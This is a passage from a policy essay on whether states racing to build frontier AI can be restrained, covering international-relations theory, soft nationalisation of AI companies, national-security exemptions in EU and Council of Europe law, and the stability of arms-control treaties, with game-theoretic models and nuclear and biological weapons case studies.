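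The United States has shown that a powerful member can disable the body that rules on disputes. It blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. A country that loses a trade ruling can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to this body, which has no judges.

Hathaway and Shapiro distinguish penalties by who has to cooperate for them to work. A boycott needs only the states that impose it. But if a port forbids a substandard oil tanker to sail and the crew ignores the order, someone must physically stop the ship. Other countries could boycott American or Chinese AI products, or refuse to supply parts, as governments already do with export controls on chips. However, a state with enough chips and electricity at home can keep training while the boycott lasts, just as the crew can ignore the port's order,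 and no one can physically stop the state without risking a war between nuclear powers.

Outcasting, like every kind of enforcement, depends on detection, because other members cannot shut out a state for a breach they have not noticed. It also works best on a state that expects to need its partners for a long time. A government that expects AI to give it a decisive lead may conclude that it will soon matter less whether other countries want to trade with it.

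### Whether anarchy leads to rivalry

Waltz treated self-help as a consequence of anarchy. Alexander Wendt, another theorist of international relations, argues in *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992) that self-help is instead an institution, which states created by the way they treated one another and could in principle replace. British missiles worry the United States less than Soviet missiles did, though the United States shared no higher authority with either country.

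Wendt imagines a first meeting with aliens. If they arrive with a thousand spaceships and destroy New York, people will treat them as enemies. If they come in one ship and seem to say that they are peaceful, people will probably make some reassuring gesture, and the aliens will respond to it. After enough exchanges, each side has a settled view of the other, and anarchy does not determine what that view will be. He also objects to planning for the worst case. An attack is always possible, but sensible people act on how probable it is, judging by what the other side does.

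If Wendt is right, states could avoid a race even if premise 3 is true. The American and Chinese governments might come to regard an uncontrolled AI system as a common danger and each other as partners in preventing it. On his theory, they could also fail to do so if each treats the other's laboratories as a threat, because each will then see its suspicions confirmed.

Wendt concedes, however, that a single aggressive state can force the rest to compete, because "one predator will best a hundred pacifists". In a large group, the others may be able to unite against it. But if there are only two states and one is predatory, he writes, the other must look after its own security or "pay the price". The contest at the frontier of AI is close to this two-state case. Wendt adds that competitive habits are hard to change once they exist, partly because leaders have made commitments to allies and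 voters that are difficult to break.

In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Fiammenghi (2018) defends Waltz, arguing that he never assumed all states are selfish. Waltz claimed that competition continues unless all, or almost all, states become permanently peaceful, a consensus that is hard to reach and harder to keep. Peaceful states still have to take precautions against the others. Fiammenghi also finds no evidence that all the states in a system have ever shared the same norms, which Wendt's account would require.

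Wendt's process is hard to apply to AI, mainly because it needs many rounds in which each side can see what the other has done. Rivals can see a fleet turn back, but a paused training run inside a secret programme looks much like one that is still going. A state that wrongly trusts its rival may also have no chance to correct its mistake if the rival's lead becomes decisive first. Wendt shows that states are not bound to race, but a government that has to decide within a year or two cannot rely on trust that takes much longer to grow.

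### A duty that nobody can enforce

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, although no treaty mentions such a duty. They start with the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which governments should not delay preventing serious and irreversible harm merely because scientists are uncertain about it. They combine this with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. In their view, states must therefore regulate AI, since experts generally agree that the risk is above zero and the harm could hardly be greater.

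The argument is reasonable but not settled law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact scope of the precautionary principle, and states might resist extending it from rivers and chemicals to software. The duty is also loose enough that a government could say it fulfils it by testing its models, or even that it must stay ahead to protect its people from a less careful rival.

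Even if every lawyer agreed that the duty required a state to halt its programme, someone would still have to enforce it. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life. The United States has ratified it, but the committee that oversees the treaty cannot compel a government to follow its views. The International Court of Justice would need consent that neither state is likely to give, and a veto would block the Security Council.

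The most promising route is probably an advisory opinion. The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice a legal question without the consent of the states concerned. In July 2025 the court answered one about climate change, finding that states have a duty to prevent serious harm to the climate. A similar opinion on AI would not bind a government, but it would give critics, voters and national judges a standard to use against it.

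The Commerce Department could punish Anthropic for neglecting a duty the department had given it. A powerful state, by contrast, can have a duty that nobody has the power to enforce. Much constitutional law is also unenforceable in this way, because no higher police force exists to make a government obey its own courts.

### Which states the premise covers

Premise 3, that rival great powers compete under no outside authority, can be put more exactly: stronger states can coerce most others, but nobody can order the few that lead in AI to stop. Iraq in 1991 was not free to run its weapons programmes as it liked, and a small country that started a reckless AI programme today might not be either.

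Which states are exempt depends on more than legal privilege. Britain has a veto in the Security Council, yet Lake counted it among the countries that remained subordinate to the United States in security after the Cold War. India has no veto, but any state that tried to enforce an order against it would have to account for its nuclear weapons. The United States and China have the veto, nuclear weapons, large home economies and no protector whose orders they must consider. Other countries can put pressure on them through boycotts or threats but cannot command them.

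Because so few states are exempt, an agreement to slow down might need the consent of only two governments to cover most frontier AI development. But if either refused, no majority of other countries could consent on its behalf.

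## What changes when the state becomes the developer

Under Premise 4, AI development moves from companies, which a government can stop, to governments, which nobody can stop. How much restraint this removes depends on who was competing before the change.

The table compares four arrangements. In the third row, *soft nationalisation* means that a government gradually gains more control over private AI companies through contracts, equity, export rules and security demands, without taking them over.

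| Arrangement | Who can order a developer to stop | Is that authority competing? | Competitors it cannot order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firms in one country | The national government | No | None |
| Rival firms in several countries | Each government, for firms on its territory | No, though it may want its own firms to win | Firms abroad, which it can only press through markets and supplies |
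| Private firms under soft nationalisation | The same government, with more information and more means of pressure | Partly, as investor or main customer | Firms and state programmes abroad |
| Rival state programmes | Only the government that runs the programme | Yes | Every foreign programme |

Suppose three frontier companies operate in the United States and two in China, making ten pairs of rivals. In four of those pairs, both companies are under the same government, which could slow them both. The other six pairs cross the border, and no authority governs both companies. If each government then merges its companies into one state programme, the only remaining rivalry is between the two states, with no authority above them. The mergers end the four rivalries that a government could have regulated, while the cross-border rivalry continues between fewer organisations and remains unregulated.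 But each country loses a government that could judge AI models without having built them.

### Fear of foreign rivals

Governments could slow AI companies at home, but they hesitate because companies abroad would carry on. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained helps national security more than oversight would by preventing harm, so they want their country to win the race before it writes the rules.

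Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds this reasoning in both countries. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban never took effect. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Companies have also used the argument. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, though three years later he called for a slower pace himself.

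These examples are better evidence of how politicians and companies argue than of what governments would have done without a rival. Companies have commercial reasons to resist regulation, and Abiri admits that the evidence about China is circumstantial because officials there deliberate in private. Fear of foreigners can also lead a government to intervene, as with the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. But that directive kept a finished model away from foreigners, whereas a limit on training would have slowed an American company while its Chinese rivals continued.

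Abiri thinks the bargain is a bad one even for a government that cares only about security. He disputes its three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow development a lot, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. These early figures measure users' preferences and may be a poor guide to military abilities. Abiri also accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year's superiority brought a decisive advantage, which many advocates of racing expect.

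His account of the politics holds up better than his forecast about leads. Regulators in Washington and Beijing have power over AI companies (premise 2), but with no authority above both countries (premise 3), each is reluctant to use it for fear of falling behind. The same fear weakens international commitments. According to Abiri, the only binding promise in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, was to meet again. The lack of a higher authority therefore already limits what governments do about private companies, and a state takeover would partly remove a power that they were leaving unused.

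### Control without ownership

A sudden seizure of the AI industry is unlikely. Several frontier developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose other businesses depend on the same models and data centres. Buying these companies would be extremely expensive, and seizing them would lead to years of litigation. A government can get most of what it wants for less money by demanding reports on large training runs, stationing inspectors in laboratories, requiring its approval of major customers, or appointing directors. In 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, although private investors continued to hold shares.

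Kalash notes that the US government has taken a stake in the chip maker Intel, and that the Indian government may take one in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes the government and the leading laboratories as increasingly dependent on each other. The government needs the laboratories to keep its strategic edge and support the stock market, and the laboratories accept official control because they need the government's goodwill. He expects officials to tighten that control as the dangers become more visible, often by telling companies informally what they want, without any new law.

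The tools of soft nationalisation affect a race in different ways. If officials had to approve every large training run, they could slow all domestic developers together. An inspector inside a laboratory could see a problem before a competitor reported it. A government with such powers might restrain companies better than an ordinary regulator could, without becoming a developer itself.

Kalash warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may be slower to investigate it or hold it liable for harm, because the state would be its shareholder, customer and regulator at once. He proposes an independent public fund with capped or suspended voting rights, kept separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the fund would still gain when its companies did well, which could give a finance minister a reason to favor them.

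Informal control is also hard to scrutinise. Companies that obey private requests can't compare what officials have asked each of them to do, and outsiders can't check whether the requests make anyone safer. Leicht therefore wants to divide power over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. Without these divisions, soft nationalisation could give officials most of an owner's power with little of the scrutiny that a public agency receives.

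### When the regulator is also the operator

American nuclear history is the closest precedent for a government that supervises its own dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. The commission built nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power, and from 1954 it also licensed private reactors, so it judged the safety of an industry it was meant to help grow. In hearings that began in 1972, experts from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards for emergency reactor cooling.

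Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, while another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over the weapons plants and the promotion of nuclear technology. The split removed the conflict of interest for private companies by giving them a regulator that did not also promote nuclear technology. Much of the conflict remained in the state's own programme, which is the closer parallel to a frontier AI project, because the Department of Energy continued to supervise most of its own nuclear safety, including at the weapons plants.

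A department plant in Fernald, Ohio, processed uranium. Ohio sued over its pollution and settled every issue except civil penalties, which the Environmental Law Reporter (1992) puts at $250,000. The department claimed *sovereign immunity*, the rule that a government is liable only where it has consented to be. In *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Congress had not consented to fines for past violations of the Clean Water Act or the federal hazardous-waste law.

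The department conceded that a court could order it to change its conduct and impose "coercive" fines if it disobeyed. But Ohio could not punish the department for past pollution, as it could have punished a private owner. A developer that expects no penalty for past harm has less reason to be careful before anyone goes to court.

Congress changed the hazardous-waste law within six months, and states can now fine federal plants under it. Congress left the Clean Water Act unchanged, and two federal appeals courts later disagreed about whether the Clean Air Act allows such fines. A government can therefore accept liability for its own programmes, but its legislature has to do so law by law.

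Victims face a similar obstacle. Americans can sue the federal government for negligence, but not over decisions that the law leaves to officials' discretion. Nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers that they blamed on fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. A judge ruled for some of them in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because it considered the planning of the tests discretionary. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until 1990. If a federal AI model harmed someone and they challenged the decision to train or deploy it, the government would probably raise the same defence.

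Outside audits would also become harder to require. Illinois can demand one from a company, but an American state cannot regulate a federal laboratory unless Congress clearly permits it. Congress could create an independent auditor, although the auditor would need access to classified work and could publish little of what it found.

The public would also learn less. Outsiders learned of the June directive within hours, but an employee who disclosed a similar order from inside a classified programme could go to prison. AI companies keep many secrets, but they have to disclose some information to customers and investors.

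### Exemptions for defence and national security

European lawmakers exempted security work from their AI laws from the start. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that organisations supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether or not anyone has modified them. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor as well as a ministry. It also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the article but left this exclusion in place.

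Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that defence policy falls under public international law. No court or council can enforce that law against the United States or China.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a government used a model for defence and also sold it to hospitals, the act would still cover the civilian use. *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law, so judges may narrow it. The paper also notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the act still covers.

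A state takeover of an AI company would remove little European control over training, because the EU AI Act already exempts private developers' research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. After training, a company has to sell its model to earn money, which brings the model under the act, but a government could use its model for defence indefinitely without the act applying.

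On paper, the Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, is stricter with governments than with companies. Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working for them, while parties have more choice about how to deal with other companies.

Two later paragraphs exempt a frontier state programme from most of this. Under Article 3(2), a member "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. Article 3(2) does set an expectation that such activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions, but Article 3(4) adds no such condition: "Matters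 relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A government that took over AI development to beat a rival would almost certainly describe the work as defence or national security, which both laws would allow.

### The case for a government project

The best argument for a takeover is that it could end domestic rivalry. Gan's racing labs sped up partly because each ignored the danger it created for the others. A single national project would have no domestic competitor to overtake or endanger. Its officials would also know its models firsthand, whereas in June they depended on a report from Amazon.

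Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of the leading Western developers. It predicts that a merger would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and a government could also reduce racing by regulating separate companies. Some competition also helps safety, because rival companies examine each other's models for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible.

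The effect on China is harder to predict. If the merged project pooled its computing power and moved further ahead of China, it would have more time to pause when AI became most dangerous. But China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it difficult to explain a pause to voters. Forethought is very uncertain, but guesses that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

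Governments can also make agreements that companies can't. Competitors who jointly promise to slow down may break competition law, and no American company can commit a Chinese one. Two governments could commit every developer in their countries, including those they don't own. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals that private companies made.

Supporters of public ownership add that it would put AI under officials who answer to voters rather than executives who answer to shareholders. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Congress would supervise their research, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres. Public laboratories could share their work and weigh the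 cost of each training run against its public benefit, instead of duplicating one another's runs to impress investors. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

The plan would not end domestic rivalry, because it leaves Google and Meta private. The government would compete with companies it also regulates. It could avoid this only by merging every frontier developer, but that would also remove the outside experts best able to check its work.

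In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes any form of government ownership. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump officials had discussed smaller stakes. Thierer argues that competition reveals which ideas work, while officials would have to guess which firms and methods deserve support. He prefers general regulation and broad taxes.

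His objection is that public ownership would reduce innovation. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might accept that, or even welcome it, if the same thing happened abroad. If only the American project stagnated, China would catch up, and American officials would face more pressure to cut corners.

Schneier and Sanders imagine public laboratories that work in the open, but a project to beat China would have strong reasons for secrecy. A government's motive for taking over AI development may therefore matter more than the legal form of the takeover. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to win a race to artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would probably resemble the nuclear weapons complex much more than a public university.

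### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind the case for such a programme to argue against it. People who want the United States to race assume that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. To be decisive, that advantage would have to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent.

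If that is true, a rival that expects to lose has a reason to attack the data centres before the work is finished. Good security makes the problem worse, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the model has an attack as its remaining option. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

A lead in AI is decisive only if the technology improves very quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Such quick improvement also raises the danger of losing control of AI, because it leaves little time to develop methods of controlling it. Even if control succeeds, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies would hold the same power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

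They model the choice as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers joint restraint to winning alone but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then

- holding back is worth 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
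- racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

With those payoffs, holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a little trust is enough. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed one half. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two self-interested players race although both would prefer joint restraint.

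Katzke and Futerman chose their numbers to show an order of preferences, so the dispute is over how much leaders value winning alone. A leader who is confident of controlling superintelligence will value it highly. The danger to democracy may not deter that leader either, because the people deciding whether to race are the ones who would gain power at home. A model that gives each state a single payoff leaves out this difference between the interests of rulers and citizens.

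Distrust can also push a cautious government into racing. In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will accept the 10 per cent risk. It would choose differently if it had good evidence that China was holding back too.

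Most of these dangers come from a race to superintelligence, whoever owns the laboratories. China could also fear a private American model if it expected Washington to seize the model. A state programme adds to this fear by removing doubt about who would command the result. It also lets the government that hopes to gain from the programme decide whether to continue it.

### When a takeover removes restraint and when it adds some

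A state takeover of AI companies would remove the most restraint if the government had been using its power to regulate them. Suppose Washington had limited the computing power each company could use for training, and enforced the limit with inspections and fines. If it then merged the companies into a defence programme, the limit would become an internal policy that officials could relax in secret. The European Commission could no longer ask for a model to be withdrawn if the programme kept it for military use, and people harmed by the model would find it harder to win damages.

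In the United States of late 2026, a takeover would remove less restraint, because the government had not limited the pace of training and Chinese companies were already beyond its reach. Fear of foreign rivals had helped to prevent such a limit, and nationalisation would mainly expose its absence. It would also end the possibility of a later government imposing a limit from outside, and remove the lawsuits and publicity that private developers still face. Legislators, judges and voters could provide some of the lost restraint if they can learn what the programme is doing.

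State control might add restraint if it covered every frontier developer in a country and the country's leaders wanted to slow down. They would no longer have to worry about one domestic company overtaking another, and they could offer a rival government a limit on all of the country's frontier development. The offer would be more credible if an agency with no part in building the models had the power to halt the programme.

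Putting the rivals in the same project would bring the largest gain. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea of governments developing AGI jointly. If the United States and China both took part and ran no separate programmes, there would be no race between them to restrain. But each could restart its own programme, so the joint project would last only as long as both kept to the treaty.

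## How treaties bind states that are free to leave

No authority can order the United States or China to stop developing AI, but each could promise the other to stop. According to premise 5, such a promise, like every other restraint on a state, is weaker than a government's power over a company. Governments have made such promises about weapons for more than a century, and most modern arms treaties let their members leave. A member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave by giving three months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The member judges for itself whether they have. Anthropic, by contrast, could not have ended its obligation to obey Lutnick's letter by giving the Commerce Department notice.

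### Reciprocity without an enforcer

States keep many agreements that they could leave. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the American political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane explain this partly by *reciprocity*. Each state complies because the other does, and expects the other to stop if it cheats. This threat is believable because a state that discovers it has been complying alone is usually better off resuming the activity it gave up.

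Axelrod found this pattern even between armies at war. On the Western Front in the First World War, infantry units that faced each other for weeks often aimed to miss or shelled at predictable hours, because a unit that did real damage soon suffered the same. They did so even though the two sides did not trust each other and their commanders wanted them to fight. The truces broke down when headquarters began ordering raids, which soldiers could not fake.

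The simplest reciprocal strategy is Tit for Tat, in which a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod (2000) explains that reciprocity can work even among selfish players because they do not know when the game will end. If they knew which round was the last, each would cheat in it, since nobody could retaliate afterwards. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

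### How long a breach can stay hidden

Suppose two states agree to hold back, and each will resume racing for good once it finds that the other has cheated. Whether cheating pays depends on five quantities:

- R is what a state gets in each period while both hold back.
- T is what it gets in each period while it cheats and the other still holds back.
- P is what it gets in each period once both are racing.
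- k is the number of periods before the other side detects the breach.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next period relative to this one.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A state that keeps the agreement gets R for ever, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A cheat gets T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

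δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a cheating state gains each period until it is caught, and the denominator is how much its payoff then drops.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.5. If detection takes six periods, the left side is 0.531 and the agreement holds, because restraint is worth 30 and cheating is worth only 28.7. If detection takes seven periods, the left side falls to 0.478 and the agreement fails, because cheating is then worth 30.9.

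These numbers are invented, so the six-period limit does not apply to any real treaty. In practice, k must also include the time the injured state takes to respond. If its intelligence officers know about a breach but its government argues about the evidence for years, the cheating state keeps receiving T.

The weight δ reflects how patient a government is and how likely it thinks the relationship is to continue. At δ = 0.7, the same agreement survives a delay of one period but not of two. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or expects a war, may therefore cheat on terms that a more secure leader would keep.

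The condition covers only the cheating state's incentives, not the harm its partner suffers before discovering the cheating. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does a state little harm. A state that might not survive six periods of being cheated could refuse to sign, even if its partner had no reason to cheat.

States also have to recognise cheating when it happens. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that cooperation depends partly on states being able to tell it from defection. If retaliation is permanent, one false alarm ends the agreement. Real governments usually begin with complaints and consultations, which protect states that have been wrongly accused but also give cheaters more time.

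In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, joint restraint (R) is worth 10 and racing alone (T) only 2, so a state gains nothing by cheating on a partner that holds back, however long the breach stays hidden. The condition matters if leaders believe that winning alone is better than joint restraint, as many supporters of a race do.

### When retaliation comes too late

*Breakout* means gaining a decisive lead by breaking an agreement before the others can detect the breach and respond. The condition above assumes that detection pushes the cheat down to P. Suppose instead that the cheat keeps part of its lead and gets W in each later period. W then replaces P:

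δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − W)

If W is 2, the right side rises from 0.5 to 0.667, and the longest tolerable delay falls from six periods to three. If W reaches 3, the same payoff as joint restraint, the right side is 1 and the agreement cannot survive even one period of undetected cheating, because the other state's retaliation would leave the cheat no worse off than if it had kept its word.

Patience normally helps an agreement last, but under breakout it makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government puts more weight on a permanent lead. If W is 4, cheating beats restraint at every value of δ, and the total gain grows as δ rises. The other side can prevent this only by detecting the cheating before the lead becomes decisive.

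Nuclear arms control has tolerated slow detection because a state can't easily gain a decisive advantage over a large arsenal by cheating. A country with hundreds of warheads on submarines can still destroy an enemy that has secretly built a few hundred more. If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, there would be much less time to detect cheating. The racing labs in Gan's model reach their goal in 18 months. Abiri's evidence that leads in AI shrink suggests there may be more time, because W would fall back towards P as the rival caught up.

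### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. The size of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years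 after the convention took effect.

Detection was slow, and the threat of retaliation was weak. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Reciprocity works poorly if one side would hold back anyway, and American leaders had little wish to resume the programme. The Soviet Union therefore had little reason to fear that breaking the convention would end American restraint.

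Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on visits to laboratories, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The convention still has no inspectors.

### Intermediate-range missiles

Inspectors were central to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each could send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. The Americans also kept a permanent team outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets kept one outside an American plant at Magna in Utah.

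The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, as early as 2008. They accused Russia publicly in 2014, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Russia denied the charge and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon tested a land-based cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

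The United States therefore retaliated about 11 years after the first suspected tests. It could wait that long because one new type of missile did not upset the nuclear balance. It also had a reason to leave that was unrelated to Russian cheating, since China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range.

The treaty removed a whole class of weapons for a generation, which is more than any government has done about AI companies. But the alleged breach began after inspections had ended, so the treaty's early success is weak evidence that states would keep a similar ban without inspections.

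### North Korea

North Korea obtained nuclear weapons even though inspectors found early evidence against it. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium, a bomb material, than it had declared. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

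In a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, claiming that only one day remained on its earlier notice of withdrawal. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

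In North Korea's case, the response failed more than the detection did. South Korea and Japan did not build nuclear weapons in response. Sanctions have hurt North Korea's economy, but its leaders evidently consider the weapons worth the damage. North Korea did not gain a decisive lead over anyone, but it got far enough that taking its weapons away would be very dangerous for other states.

The diplomacy still froze the plutonium program for about eight years. A similar delay under an AI agreement could be very valuable if developers used it to make their systems safer.

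### New START and what followed

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged data. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, including the inspections, but said it would respect the limits. By then the pandemic and a dispute over access had stopped inspections for nearly three years.

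Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's deployment limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump rejected the offer on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). He wanted a new treaty instead, and The Diplomatic Insight's *Trump Rejects Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* reports that he called the old one badly negotiated and "grossly violated".

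China was the other reason. In *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, a statement for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that true arms control is impossible without China. American critics of New START argued that it kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter both China and Russia.

Reciprocity is harder with three states than with two. If Washington wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Moscow insists on equality with Washington, both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in October that Russia also wants to count the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

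Two days after New START expired, the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If the deal existed, nobody appears to have renewed it. In October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* described the United States and Russia as having, for the first time since the 1970s, no formal arms-control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement. Some Cold War agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings remained, but they did not limit arsenals.

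It is too early to tell how much the loss of the limits has changed the arsenals. Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates, reported in Tiền Phong's *Nga mở rộng kho vũ khí hạt nhân*, put Russia's deployed warheads at 1,588 in 2022 and 1,796 in 2026, and America's at about 1,770. The latest Russian estimate is for January, before the treaty expired. These totals do not prove that either country broke the treaty, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Since March, the Trump administration has been reviewing whether to build a larger and more varied arsenal, according to a *Foreign Affairs* analysis summarised in Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*.

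On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. China and the United States had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, after which China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Before the summit, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. The omission could mean China has become more flexible, but it is weak evidence of that.

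In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), as published by Xinhua, the three leaders called state consent and the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. Any limits that come out of the dialogue will therefore almost certainly depend on each state's continued consent.

### Obedience and depth

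These treaties are famous partly because they broke down, so they may make treaties in general seem weaker than they are. The American lawyer Louis Henkin argued in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that nearly all states keep nearly all their international obligations nearly all the time. Most of this compliance gets no attention, such as when governments respect the immunity of foreign diplomats or let airliners cross their territory. They do so because they want the same treatment and because their officials are used to following the rules.

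George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to this kind of optimism in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that compliance is high because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They call a treaty *deep* if it moves states far from what they would have done without it. Deep treaties create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger penalties.

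The stability condition gives the same result. If a treaty requires so little that T is only 3.2 while R is 3 and P is 1, the right side falls to about 0.09. At δ = 0.9, the agreement remains stable with a detection delay of 22 periods. Perfect compliance with such a treaty is weak evidence of how the same governments would act under a limit that required them to give up something they valued.

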